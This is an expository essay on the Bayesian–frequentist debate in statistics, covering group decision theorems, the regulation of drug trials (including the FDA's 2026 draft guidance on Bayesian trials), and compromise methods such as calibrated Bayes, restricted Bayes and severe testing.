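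Two theorems generalize the difficulty. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered groups that pool their members' probabilities into one distribution, pool their utilities separately, and then maximize expected utility. They proved that no such method always respects unanimous preferences unless it takes the group's probabilities from a single member. In 1995 Philippe Mongin required the group's preferences to satisfy Savage's axioms. He proved that if the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, such a group can respect their unanimous preferences only by adopting one member's preferences.

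When a group shares a loss, the mixture prior respects every unanimous preference, so the theorems do not affect it. But they mean that Savage's theory of a rational person does not carry over to groups in general. A group can either give up Savage's axioms, as Critch's machine in effect does by using each player's own beliefs, or give up some unanimous preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities, which excludes the duel. They proved that under this condition the group's probability is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utility a weighted average of their utilities.

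The restriction seems right for the duel, where at least one man is badly mistaken and may die as a result. It is harder to justify for two investors who trade shares because each expects the price to move in their favor. Forbidding every such trade would override people's judgments about their own affairs.

### Minimax as a compromise

A group that cannot agree on weights can use minimax, which Savage interpreted as a form of compromise. For each member, the group calculates how much worse each rule is, under that member's prior, than the rule the member would have chosen alone. It then adopts the rule whose largest difference across members is smallest.

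Suppose the optimist and the sceptic have to decide whether a hospital adopts the treatment. The loss is 3 if the hospital adopts it and it doesn't work, and 1 if the hospital rejects it and it works, so adoption makes sense only if the treatment has more than a 75% chance of working. The optimist wants to adopt it after a positive test. The sceptic never wants to, because even a positive test raises the sceptic's probability that it works to 50% at most. Never adopting gives the optimist an extra expected loss of 0.52, and adopting after a positive test gives the sceptic an extra 0.32. If they instead toss a biased coin after a positive test, with a 62% chance of adoption, the extra expected loss is only 0.20 for each of them.

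This compromise is also Pareto-optimal, because it is a Bayes rule for the mixture that puts weight 0.38 on the optimist's prior. Under that mixture, the group is indifferent after a positive test. A single Bayesian would gain nothing by tossing the coin, but two people who disagree can use it so that each gives up something, rather than one giving up everything.

If, for each possible value of θ, the group has a member who is certain of it, then each member's sacrifice is the regret at that member's θ, and the group's rule is the minimax-regret rule. Under squared error, regret equals loss, so after X heads in 16 tosses the group would estimate a coin's chance of heads by the minimax rule (X + 2)/20. Read this way, ordinary minimax is less strange, because it need not describe a person who expects the worst.

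Savage conceded that the procedure is undemocratic. A thousand optimists and one sceptic would adopt the treatment with the same 62% chance, because only the range of opinions matters, not how many people hold each one. The procedure also gives members a reason to exaggerate, since stating a more extreme prior usually pulls the compromise towards it.

### A sponsor nobody can take at its word

Exaggeration is a particular danger when a company seeks approval for a drug, because the company may know far more about the drug than the regulator does and profits from approval whether or not the drug works. Aleksey Tetenov showed in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) that a regulator can deal with such a company by committing in advance to a test with a fixed α.

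Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion in profit. A company that knows its product is useless can still pass the test by luck, with probability α. Its expected gain from running a trial is

α × $1 billion − $50 million,

which is zero at α = 5% and negative below that. In general, α must be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. Setting α lower than necessary would reject more of the useful products, so a regulator who only wants to deter companies with useless ones should choose exactly this ratio.

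The regulator's commitment to the test matters as much as the threshold it sets. If the test deters every company with a useless product, only companies with good products run trials. A Bayesian regulator who knew this would approve every product that reached a trial, whatever the results, and companies would start bringing useless products to trial again. The regulator therefore has to promise to reject products that fail the test, even when it may have reason to think they are good.

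The regulator needs no prior to use this argument for controlling α, but the argument doesn't support the same α for every trial. With a profit of $10 billion the ratio is 0.5%, and with $250 million it is 20%. Tetenov estimated the ratio at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, far above the 2.5% that regulators usually require.

Deterrence also works best on companies that know their product is useless, and most are unsure. If α is 2.5% and the test detects a working drug 80% of the time, a company breaks even on a trial when it gives its drug only a 3.2% chance of working. If every company were in that position, 48% of the approved drugs would be useless. The regulator would still be controlling the error rate as planned, but a doctor who prescribed the drugs would also want to know the 48% figure, which depends on a prior.

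### The FDA's draft on Bayesian trials

Until recently, regulators mostly let companies use Bayesian methods as long as their designs had the usual error rates. According to *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023), companies in most submissions tune their Bayesian designs to have good frequentist properties, and agencies typically recommend reporting the frequentist error rates.

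The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in January 2026, when it published the draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It starts from the standard for frequentist trials, which almost always keep the chance of any false positive, across the primary and secondary questions, at 2.5% or less in a one-sided test. A Bayesian trial usually counts as a success if

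Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability. The FDA describes several ways to choose a and c:

- A company can set c so that the chance of a false positive stays at 2.5%, usually by simulating many trials. The FDA thinks this may be appropriate when Bayesian calculations only help to run a complicated adaptive design, in which interim results change the course of the trial. It may also be useful with a noninformative prior.
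- If the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial, the regulator can read the posterior directly. A 98% probability of benefit leaves a 2% probability that the drug is ineffective, and the question is whether 2% is small enough in that context.
- The criterion can minimize an expected loss that weighs approving an ineffective drug against rejecting an effective one, and it can take account of safety, the seriousness of the disease and the other treatments available.

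A company needs the FDA's agreement to abandon the 2.5% limit. It then has to show how the design performs on average over a prior, for example by calculating the share of successful trials in which the drug really worked. In the FDA's terms, the Bayesian false positive rate is the probability that the drug does nothing given a positive conclusion, while the frequentist rate is the probability of a positive conclusion given that the drug does nothing. The 48% and the 2.5% in the example above differ in this way. The FDA also wants companies to repeat such calculations under several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones.

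In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to classical corrections for multiple comparisons because they guard against the case where all true effects are exactly zero, which he considers generally irrelevant. In Tetenov's model, however, a zero effect matters, because the rule has to deter companies whose drugs do nothing.

### Borrowing from adults for a children's trial

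The FDA is most concerned about priors that bring in data from outside the trial. One of its examples is a drug with successful trials in adults and a new trial in children. If the company used the adult results as the prior without discounting them, those results would already meet the usual success criteria before any child took part, and would often overwhelm the results of the children's trial.

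Suppose the adult trials estimate the effect at 0.4 on some scale, with a standard error of 0.1, and the children's trial will have a standard error of 0.2. The FDA discusses several ways to discount the adult data, including a mixture prior. Suppose half of the prior's weight is on the adult result and half is on a vague normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Estimate in children | Probability of benefit, adult prior alone | Weight on the adult data after the trial | Probability of benefit, mixture prior |
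|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | over 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| 0 | over 0.999 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| −0.2 | 0.999 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

With the adult prior alone, the probability of benefit is still 99.9% after a children's trial that points towards harm. With the mixture, the weight shifts towards the component that predicted the data better, as it did for the optimist and the sceptic. The two components can represent the opinions of a doctor who thinks children respond as adults do and a doctor who ignores the adult data.

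The mixture still makes it easier to approve a useless drug. If success requires a 97.5% probability of benefit, a drug that does nothing for children succeeds in 11% of trials. A drug that works as well in children as in adults succeeds in 78%, compared with 52% for an ordinary test at the 2.5% level. To lower the 11% to 2.5%, the required probability must rise to 99.5%. A trial then succeeds only if its estimate is at least 0.39, as in the ordinary test, so the adult data no longer affect the result.

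In slides for a forum on disrupted trials, the statistician Chris Jennison also argues that the prior can do little to affect the inferences once the rejection probabilities are fixed both for no effect and for the effect the trial aims to detect. The prior can still shape the design, because a company can choose the sequential trial with the smallest expected sample size, averaged over the prior, among those with the required error rates. A version of Wald's theorem shows that the Bayesian and frequentist approaches lead to the same set of optimal designs.

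The FDA advises against using the rise in the false-positive rate to measure how much information a prior borrows. The agency says it is philosophically inconsistent to judge a prior that assumes an effect by what happens when there is none. This objection is fair if everyone accepts the prior. But a regulator who suspects the prior is wrong has good reason to ask what happens when the drug does nothing. The FDA does ask for simulations in which the prior and the data conflict, and these include that case.

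### How a company has to justify its prior

When the FDA gives up the fixed error rate, it needs another protection against companies that choose a favourable prior, which most of the draft's requirements provide. A company should specify the prior in the trial's protocol and explain every assumption behind it. To borrow outside data, it needs to justify strongly why the data are relevant and whether a trial without borrowing would be feasible. It also has to review all the relevant evidence, including any that gives reason for scepticism, list the sources it left out and why, and show that it did not pick only the favourable studies.

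The company should then measure the prior's influence, for example as an *effective sample size*, the number of patients whose data would provide as much information as the prior. In the children's example, the undiscounted adult result is as precise as a trial four times the size of the children's trial. After the trial, the company reports the results under alternative priors that borrow different amounts from the adult result.

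The FDA has accepted such analyses in some cases. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of a late-stage trial of Rebyota used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier trial. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, FDA reviewers judged that the disease was similar enough in children and adults to justify borrowing adult data in supportive analyses.

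The guidance is still a nonbinding draft. The FDA took comments on it until March 13, 2026, and had not finalized it by the autumn, since CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance* announced an October 14 session at which the agency would explain the draft.

The comments show that the draft leaves much open. In *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, asked the FDA to spell out when it expects companies to control the false-positive rate, when this is optional, and when other criteria can replace it. The drug makers' association PhRMA worried that the same documentation demands would apply to noninformative priors, where there is less to justify. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted the FDA to treat adult data as more relevant for adolescents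 than for small children.

Statisticians disagree as well. In *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), Gelman discusses three comments on the draft published in the medical journal *JAMA*. He and his co-authors argue that transparent Bayesian methods can improve on the informal clinical judgment that already influences the FDA's decisions. Another group, including Thomas Fleming and Scott Evans, refers to protecting evidentiary standards in the title of its comment. A written prior can at least be criticized, while informal judgment lets priors in unseen. But checking a prior takes a regulator far more time than checking that a company has kept to the 2.5% limit.

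### Six designs for one trial

Regulators and funders can also compare the two schools on the same data. Forster, Novelli and Welch (2026) did this for DISC, a publicly funded British trial, in *Frequentist and Bayesian Sequential Experiments for Pandemic-Disrupted Clinical Trials*. DISC tested whether an injection of the enzyme collagenase was no worse than surgery for Dupuytren's contracture, a condition in which cords in the palm pull the fingers inwards (*Collagenase injection versus limited fasciectomy surgery to treat Dupuytren's contracture*, 2024).

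The COVID-19 pandemic seriously disrupted recruitment, and the trial's managers had to decide whether and when to restart it, which the original plan did not cover. Forster and his colleagues applied four frequentist and two Bayesian designs to the trial's data. All six led to the trial's own conclusion about which treatment was superior, but they differed on restarting recruitment and so used different amounts of information to reach it.

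We cannot conclude from one trial that such agreement is typical. The disagreement is not surprising, because the value of recruiting more patients depends on what they cost, how many future patients the result will affect and how uncertain the treatments' effects still are. A Bayesian decision analysis can combine these factors in one calculation, while a frequentist design is mainly based on how much more information is needed to achieve the planned error rates.

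Forster and his colleagues suggest that policy-makers in a future pandemic could apply a range of statistical models to the same data to see whether the choice of method matters for their decision. If the methods lead to different recommendations, the policy-makers face the same problem as the optimist and the sceptic, and need weights or a compromise that they chose before seeing the recommendations.

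## Compromise positions and the case for a single school

If one school could decide every case, nobody would have to weigh conflicting recommendations, and some people think one school should. The statisticians Frank Harrell, a former frequentist turned Bayesian, and Norm Matloff argued the question on X in March 2025, and Matloff (2025) later pieced the thread together in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*. Others look for a middle way. The statistician Debabrata Basu, who called the Bayesian and Neyman–Pearson–Wald theories the two poles of statistical thought, wished them success where even Fisher had failed.

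### Lindley's five steps

*Bayesian Learning* (2021) summarizes an argument that Lindley published in 2000. He held that statistics is the study of uncertainty and that probability should measure uncertainty. Probability already measures the uncertainty of the data given the parameter, so it should measure uncertainty about the parameter too, and inference is then just calculation with probabilities. Lindley denied that Bayesians merely add a prior to frequentist methods. In a passage that *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012) quotes, he complained of people who use a prior to construct a procedure and then judge it only by its frequentist properties.

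The argument depends mostly on its second step, which de Finetti and Savage supported with arguments from coherence. To make Bayes the norm everywhere, a Bayesian has to show that these arguments bind people who cannot rank every option, or who prefer known odds in Ellsberg's urn problem. A Bayesian also has to show that coherence is enough, since a coherent person can hold a prior equivalent to having seen 500 heads and 500 tails for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

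Bayesians also disagree about which rules a coherent person must follow. Lindley's rules of probability include *conglomerability*: if a statement has probability k given each of a set of cases, one of which must hold, then it has probability k. De Finetti's finitely additive distributions can violate this. Suppose two people each pick a whole number, and every number is equally likely. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so the second is larger with probability 1. By conglomerability, the second number is larger with probability 1 before anyone looks. The same reasoning applied to the second number makes the first larger with probability 1, which is a contradiction. A Bayesian who uses a uniform finitely additive prior to defend the usual interval for a normal mean has to give up one of Lindley's rules.

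### Claims that survive a severe test

Mayo and other *error statisticians* hold that data warrant a claim only if the method would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Mayo calls such a test *severe*. One reviewer in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) explains that this approach rejects subjective priors in favour of error probabilities. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, Mayo and Cox take up Neyman's suggestion that frequentist theory can be a theory of inductive inference. Like Birnbaum, who interpreted tests as evidence, they ask what one may conclude.

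The example of Lindley's paradox with 10,000 observations shows how severity works. The sample mean was 0.0196 and its standard error 0.01. The severity of the claim that the true mean exceeds some value m is the probability of a sample mean below 0.0196 if the true mean were exactly m:

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 | 0.975 |
| The mean is above 0.01 | 0.83 |
| The mean is above 0.02 | 0.48 |
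| The mean is above 0.04 | 0.02 |

So the data are good evidence for a positive mean but not for a mean above 0.02. This is a better answer to Lindley than "reject at 5%", which does not distinguish a tiny effect from a large one.

The numbers in the table are also the posterior probabilities of the four claims under a flat prior. Severity and posterior probability differ if the researcher kept sampling until the mean was 1.96 standard errors above zero. Such a researcher is certain to reach that point eventually even if the true mean is zero, so the severity of the first claim is zero, while its posterior probability is still 0.975.

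A claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false if the base rate is low. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects 95% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. When a patient tests positive, the claim that they are ill has passed a severe test, because the result would have been negative 95% of the time if they were healthy. But only 1.9% of people who test positive are ill. Neyman would have used Bayes' theorem here, since the base rate is a known frequency. An error statistician can reply that scientific theories do not come from a population with a known share of true ones. That seems right for general relativity, but less so for a laboratory that screens thousands of genes in the same way.

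A frequentist guarantee may also provide little information about the case at hand. Polson and Zantedeschi simulate an outcome that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x, where x is a known characteristic between 0 and 1. A method that uses earlier cases to set one range for everybody gives −2.51 to 2.51, which contains 90% of new outcomes overall, but 99% when x = 0 and only 79% when x = 1. They cite a 2021 theorem by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, which shows that if a method guarantees 90% for essentially every value of a continuous characteristic, whatever the distribution of the data, its ranges must have infinite expected length. So a frequentist who wants a useful guarantee for a particular patient also has to assume something about how patients resemble each other.

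### Bayesian inference with frequentist checks

According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), almost everyone, including Bayesians, is now near the frequentist end of the spectrum, because people who develop methods cannot ignore frequentist considerations. The paper's own compromise replaces probabilities with "possibilities", where a statement is as possible as the most possible case it includes. The most common compromise is *calibrated Bayes*, which uses Bayes' theorem for inference within a model and frequentist ideas to judge whether the model is adequate. George Box, Donald Rubin and Roderick Little developed it.

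Suppose 16 tosses of a coin give eight heads followed by eight tails. The usual model assumes independent tosses, so the posterior for θ, the probability of heads, depends only on the number of heads, not their order. A *posterior predictive check* can detect the problem. The statistician draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates 16 tosses with it, and repeats this many times. The real sequence switches only once. With a uniform prior, about 0.3% of the simulated sequences switch at most once, so the statistician looks for a model in which tosses depend on each other.

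Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend this practice in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They reject the usual account, in which Bayesians learn only by updating. In their view, good Bayesians propose a model, deduce what it implies and drop it if the data contradict it, an approach that has much in common with Mayo's. This concedes a lot, because dropping a model is not conditioning on the data, and the check violates the likelihood principle by depending on sequences that did not occur. A strict Bayesian would have included dependent tosses in the prior from the start, but that works only for faults someone has thought of in advance.

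The compromise also changes what a prior is. The statistician Larry Wasserman has described Bayes as the analysis of subjective beliefs, without frequency guarantees, and frequentist inference as providing those guarantees without analyzing beliefs. Gelman (2014) accepts this description of frequentist inference but not of Bayes. Gelman (2020) treats a prior as the distribution of the parameter across all the problems to which someone might apply the model, which makes it a frequency that one can be wrong about.

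In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, Gelman follows Rubin, who argued in 1984 that Bayesian statistics is for making inferences and frequentist statistics is for evaluating them. Gelman calls frequentist evaluation "the only game in town" for comparing methods, but adds that it requires deciding which properties matter and which parameter values are plausible enough to average over. He has no interest in the worst case over all parameter values, so this compromise won't satisfy a frequentist who wants a guarantee at every θ.

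A commenter on the post says that the division of labour breaks down in some hard problems. Bayesians restrict how an answer is reached, and frequentists restrict which answers are acceptable. When no Bayesian method gives an answer that meets the frequentist requirement, one of the two restrictions has to be given up. Ritov's examples with very many parameters are of this kind, at least for someone whose prior has to express an honest opinion.

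### Priors chosen for their results

*Objective Bayesians*, such as James Berger and José Bernardo, use default priors like the Jeffreys and reference priors in place of personal ones. They choose these priors partly for the error rates of the resulting methods, so they have to say which error rates matter. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, gives the most weight to what he calls empirical frequentism, the principle that a method's reported accuracy should match its actual accuracy over a long series of real and varied problems. He thinks even a subjective Bayesian should accept this, since people tend to state priors that are too narrow.

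He is less impressed by *procedural* frequentism, which imagines repeating one problem with the same θ. His example is a company that tests whether a drug relieves pain, then whether it lowers blood pressure, then whether it reduces weight, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The company can't make a false claim without rejecting the first true null hypothesis it reaches, so the chance of any false claim is at most 5%, however many claims are on the list.

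Now suppose that half of such claims are true, independently of each other, and that each test detects 80% of real effects. After one rejection, the claim is true with probability 94%. After ten straight rejections, the probability that all ten claims are true is only 55%. The guarantee still holds, because a run of ten happens only about once in 5,200 attempts. But a doctor reading a label with ten claims is looking at one of those rare runs, and cannot use the 5% to judge how far to trust the label.

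Berger thinks the best frequentist methods combine long-run accuracy with a sensible report for the data at hand. Suppose two observations each independently equal θ + 1 or θ − 1, with equal probability. If they differ, their average is θ. If they are the same, one can only guess, for example by subtracting 1. This method is right 75% of the time, but it would be silly to report 75% after seeing two different observations. A Bayesian with a flat prior reports 100% if they differ and 50% if they are the same, and these reports average 75% over repeated use.

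Objective Bayesians get this agreement by giving up the idea that a prior is someone's opinion. The Jeffreys prior changes with the stopping rule, and a reference prior can change with the parameter of interest, so one person may use several priors for the same unknown. This abandons the single probability distribution in Savage's theorem, so Lindley's argument does not support objective Bayes.

The philosopher Hanti Lin has proposed a spectrum of five positions with "frequentist Bayes" in the middle. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (Lin 2025) keeps credences and conditioning but also requires posteriors to converge to the truth, which de Finetti would not have accepted as a basic norm. In Lin's example, a scientist asks whether all ravens are black. The prior gives probability ½ to "yes" and spreads the other half over the possible positions of the first raven that is not black.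 If that half is spread evenly over infinitely many positions, the probability of "yes" stays at ½ after any finite number of black ravens, because the positions they rule out have a total probability of zero. If the positions instead get ¼, ⅛ and so on, ten black ravens raise the probability of "yes" to 99.9%.

The requirement constrains the prior now, not only in the long run, because conditioning links the prior to the posterior. In this example it excludes few priors, since any countably additive prior that gives every possibility some weight will converge to the right answer, even one that initially gives "yes" a probability of one in a billion. Lin expects the requirement to matter more for fitting curves of unknown shape, where Freedman's examples show that reasonable-looking priors can converge to the wrong answer.

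### Different methods for different problems

A looser compromise treats both schools as sources of tools. Bradley Efron and Robert Kass have defended versions of it, as did Jacob Steinhardt in 2012, before his defence of frequentist statistics. He recommended Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods when there is no good prior or the user needs a guarantee. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, recommends looking at problems in a Bayesian way, but not only in that way. Cox was more sceptical. According to a comment under *The fallacy of the excluded middle* (2018), he thought that prior information is often very important, but that insisting on quantifying its uncertainty is often a bad idea.

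To plan an experiment, each school needs ideas from the other. Bayarri and Berger take counts whose average is θ and measure the loss of an estimate by its squared error divided by √θ. The expected loss of the sample mean after n observations is then √θ/n. No single n keeps this at or below 0.1 for every θ. A best guess of 25 for θ gives n = 50, an upper limit of 100 gives n = 100, and averaging over a uniform prior from 0 to 100 gives n = 67. So to choose n, the frequentist has to use some opinion about θ, and the Bayesian has to average over data not yet observed. Bayarri and Berger think this much should not be controversial, and the disagreement starts once the data are in.

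### A cap on the largest risk

In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a more exact compromise, *restricted Bayes*. A statistician who has a prior but does not fully trust it sets a cap on risk. Among the rules whose risk never exceeds that cap, the statistician uses the one with the smallest average risk under the prior.

For the coin tossed 16 times, the estimates (X + a)/(16 + 2a) include the Bayes rule for a uniform prior (a = 1) and the minimax rule (a = 2). Setting a = 1.5 gives a rule between the two, and its risk is largest at θ = ½.

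| Rule | Average risk, uniform prior | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|
| (X + 1)/18, Bayes | 0.0093 | 0.0123 |
| (X + 1.5)/19 | 0.0095 | 0.0111 |
| (X + 2)/20, minimax | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Increasing a from 1 to 1.5 lowers the largest risk by 10% and raises the average risk by only 2%. Increasing it from 1.5 to 2 lowers the largest risk by another 10% but raises the average by 6%. Someone who only partly trusts the uniform prior may well choose a = 1.5.

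The exact solution comes from a mixture of priors. Suppose a rule never exceeds the cap, and that it is Bayes for a mixture of the statistician's prior π and a second prior ν that sits only where the rule's risk equals the cap. Any other rule within the cap has an average risk under ν that is no higher. If its average under π were lower than that of the first rule, its average under the mixture would also have to be compared:

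- Under ν, it is at most the cap, which is what the first rule has.
- Under π, it would be lower by assumption.

Its Bayes risk for the mixture would then be lower too, which is impossible. So the first rule has the lowest average risk under π of any rule within the cap.

The rule with a = 1.5 is not quite this solution. Its risk reaches the cap only at θ = ½, and mixing the uniform prior with a lump of probability at ½ gives a different rule. But no rule has an average risk below 1/108, so the exact solution can improve on 0.0095 by at most about 2%.

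The cap matters most when the prior is bad. With a prior equivalent to 500 heads and 500 tails, the ordinary Bayes rule has a risk of 0.24 for a coin that never lands heads. Under a cap of 0.0111, the same person has to use a rule whose risk never exceeds that figure for any coin. However, the rule no longer follows from anyone's opinion, and neither school says where to set the cap. Bayarri and Berger report that no formal compromise of this kind has significantly affected statistical practice. Regulators do something similar when they let a company use a prior but keep the error rate at 2.5%, though few would call it restricted Bayes.

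### Four standards that do not contain one another

Polson and Zantedeschi extend this template to systems with several parts, each with its own standard. In their system, the forecaster should be admissible. The test, which someone can stop at any time, should be an e-value process that no other such process dominates. The method for giving prediction ranges should produce ranges that have the promised coverage and are as short as possible within a given family. The strategy that forecasts round by round should have an average loss that approaches the lowest possible for each θ.

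They prove that none of the four standards implies another by constructing, for each ordered pair, a system that meets the first standard and fails the second. One system combines an admissible forecaster with a test that throws away a fixed share of its wealth after every toss, so the same test without the waste dominates it. Another combines efficient prediction ranges with the forecast S/n, which is inadmissible under logarithmic loss.

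Most of these examples are less surprising than the theorem sounds, because one part passes and a different part fails. Polson and Zantedeschi admit that the result may look like a matter of definition, but answer that all the parts are in use and concern the same coin. One example is stronger because it applies two standards to the same forecasts. A forecaster who is certain that θ is 0.3 always forecasts 0.3, and this is admissible. If θ is 0.7, the forecaster loses 0.950 per toss on average, against 0.611 for someone who knows θ, and this gap does not shrink with more tosses.

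The theorem does not show that the standards conflict. If θ is bounded away from 0 and 1, a forecaster with a version of the Jeffreys prior satisfies both the first and the last, and prediction ranges with guaranteed coverage can be added to any forecaster. The theorem also does not refute the Bayesian, who can use one prior for all four parts and, in each part, choose the option with the lowest average risk among those that meet the guarantee. But a user who has checked one guarantee cannot assume the others. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that ranking whole systems by a combined standard would add a choice that the four standards do not supply.

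### Does choosing by context need a higher rule?

Someone who uses Bayesian methods for some problems and frequentist methods for others must have some way of choosing between them. A Bayesian can argue that this choice is itself a decision under uncertainty. If the person makes such choices consistently, in the sense of Savage's axioms, then by Savage's theorem they act as if maximizing expected utility under some subjective probabilities, and so are Bayesian in how they choose methods.

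This has some merit. As with the lamps from two warehouses, rules that are each admissible on their own can be dominated as a pair if they correspond to different priors. The minimax rules for 16 and 1,600 coin tosses, (X + 2)/20 and (X + 20)/1,640, are another such pair. If the number of tosses is picked at random, with equal probability for each, using (X + 2.01)/20.02 and (X + 10)/1,620 instead lowers the total risk for every θ.

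But the improvement is between 0.16% and 0.30%, which hardly matters in practice. It also exists only because both experiments concern the same θ and the statistician is willing to add their losses. If one method is used to estimate a coin's bias and the other to decide whether to approve a drug, the two problems share no unknown over which the methods could conflict, and using both is not incoherent.

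A rule that governs the use of both schools' methods need not rest on a prior either. If a Bayesian and a frequentist method both forecast a long series of outcomes, the exponential-weights algorithm can combine their forecasts, giving more weight to the method that has performed better so far. Under logarithmic loss, its total loss is at most 0.69 above that of the better method, even if neither method is right. A Bayesian may claim this rule too, since its weights follow Bayes' theorem. The guarantee applies only to a series of observable outcomes, which a single drug approval does not provide.

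If a pluralist must justify the choice of method by some rule, then a Bayesian must also justify choosing Savage's axioms, and a frequentist must justify choosing error rates. Each justification can then be questioned in the same way. Savage ended this regress by asking readers whether, on reflection, they accepted the axioms. A pluralist is just as entitled to stop at a judgment about a particular problem, though others will find that judgment harder to predict or check.

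A pluralist does need to choose the method before seeing the results. *My basic question is do we really need data to be analysed* (2024), by the medical statistician Ram Bajpai, describes reviews of medical evidence that report Bayesian and classical results together and treat their agreement as validation. Agreement is weak support if both analyses use the same doubtful model, and having two results lets researchers pick the one they prefer. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 12 times and claims that it favours heads if either the P value or the posterior probability of θ ≤ ½ under a uniform prior is below 5%. If the coin is fair, the P value alone would lead to this claim 1.9% of the time. Using whichever number is smaller raises the rate to 7.3%, because 9 heads give a P value of 0.073 but a posterior probability of 0.046.
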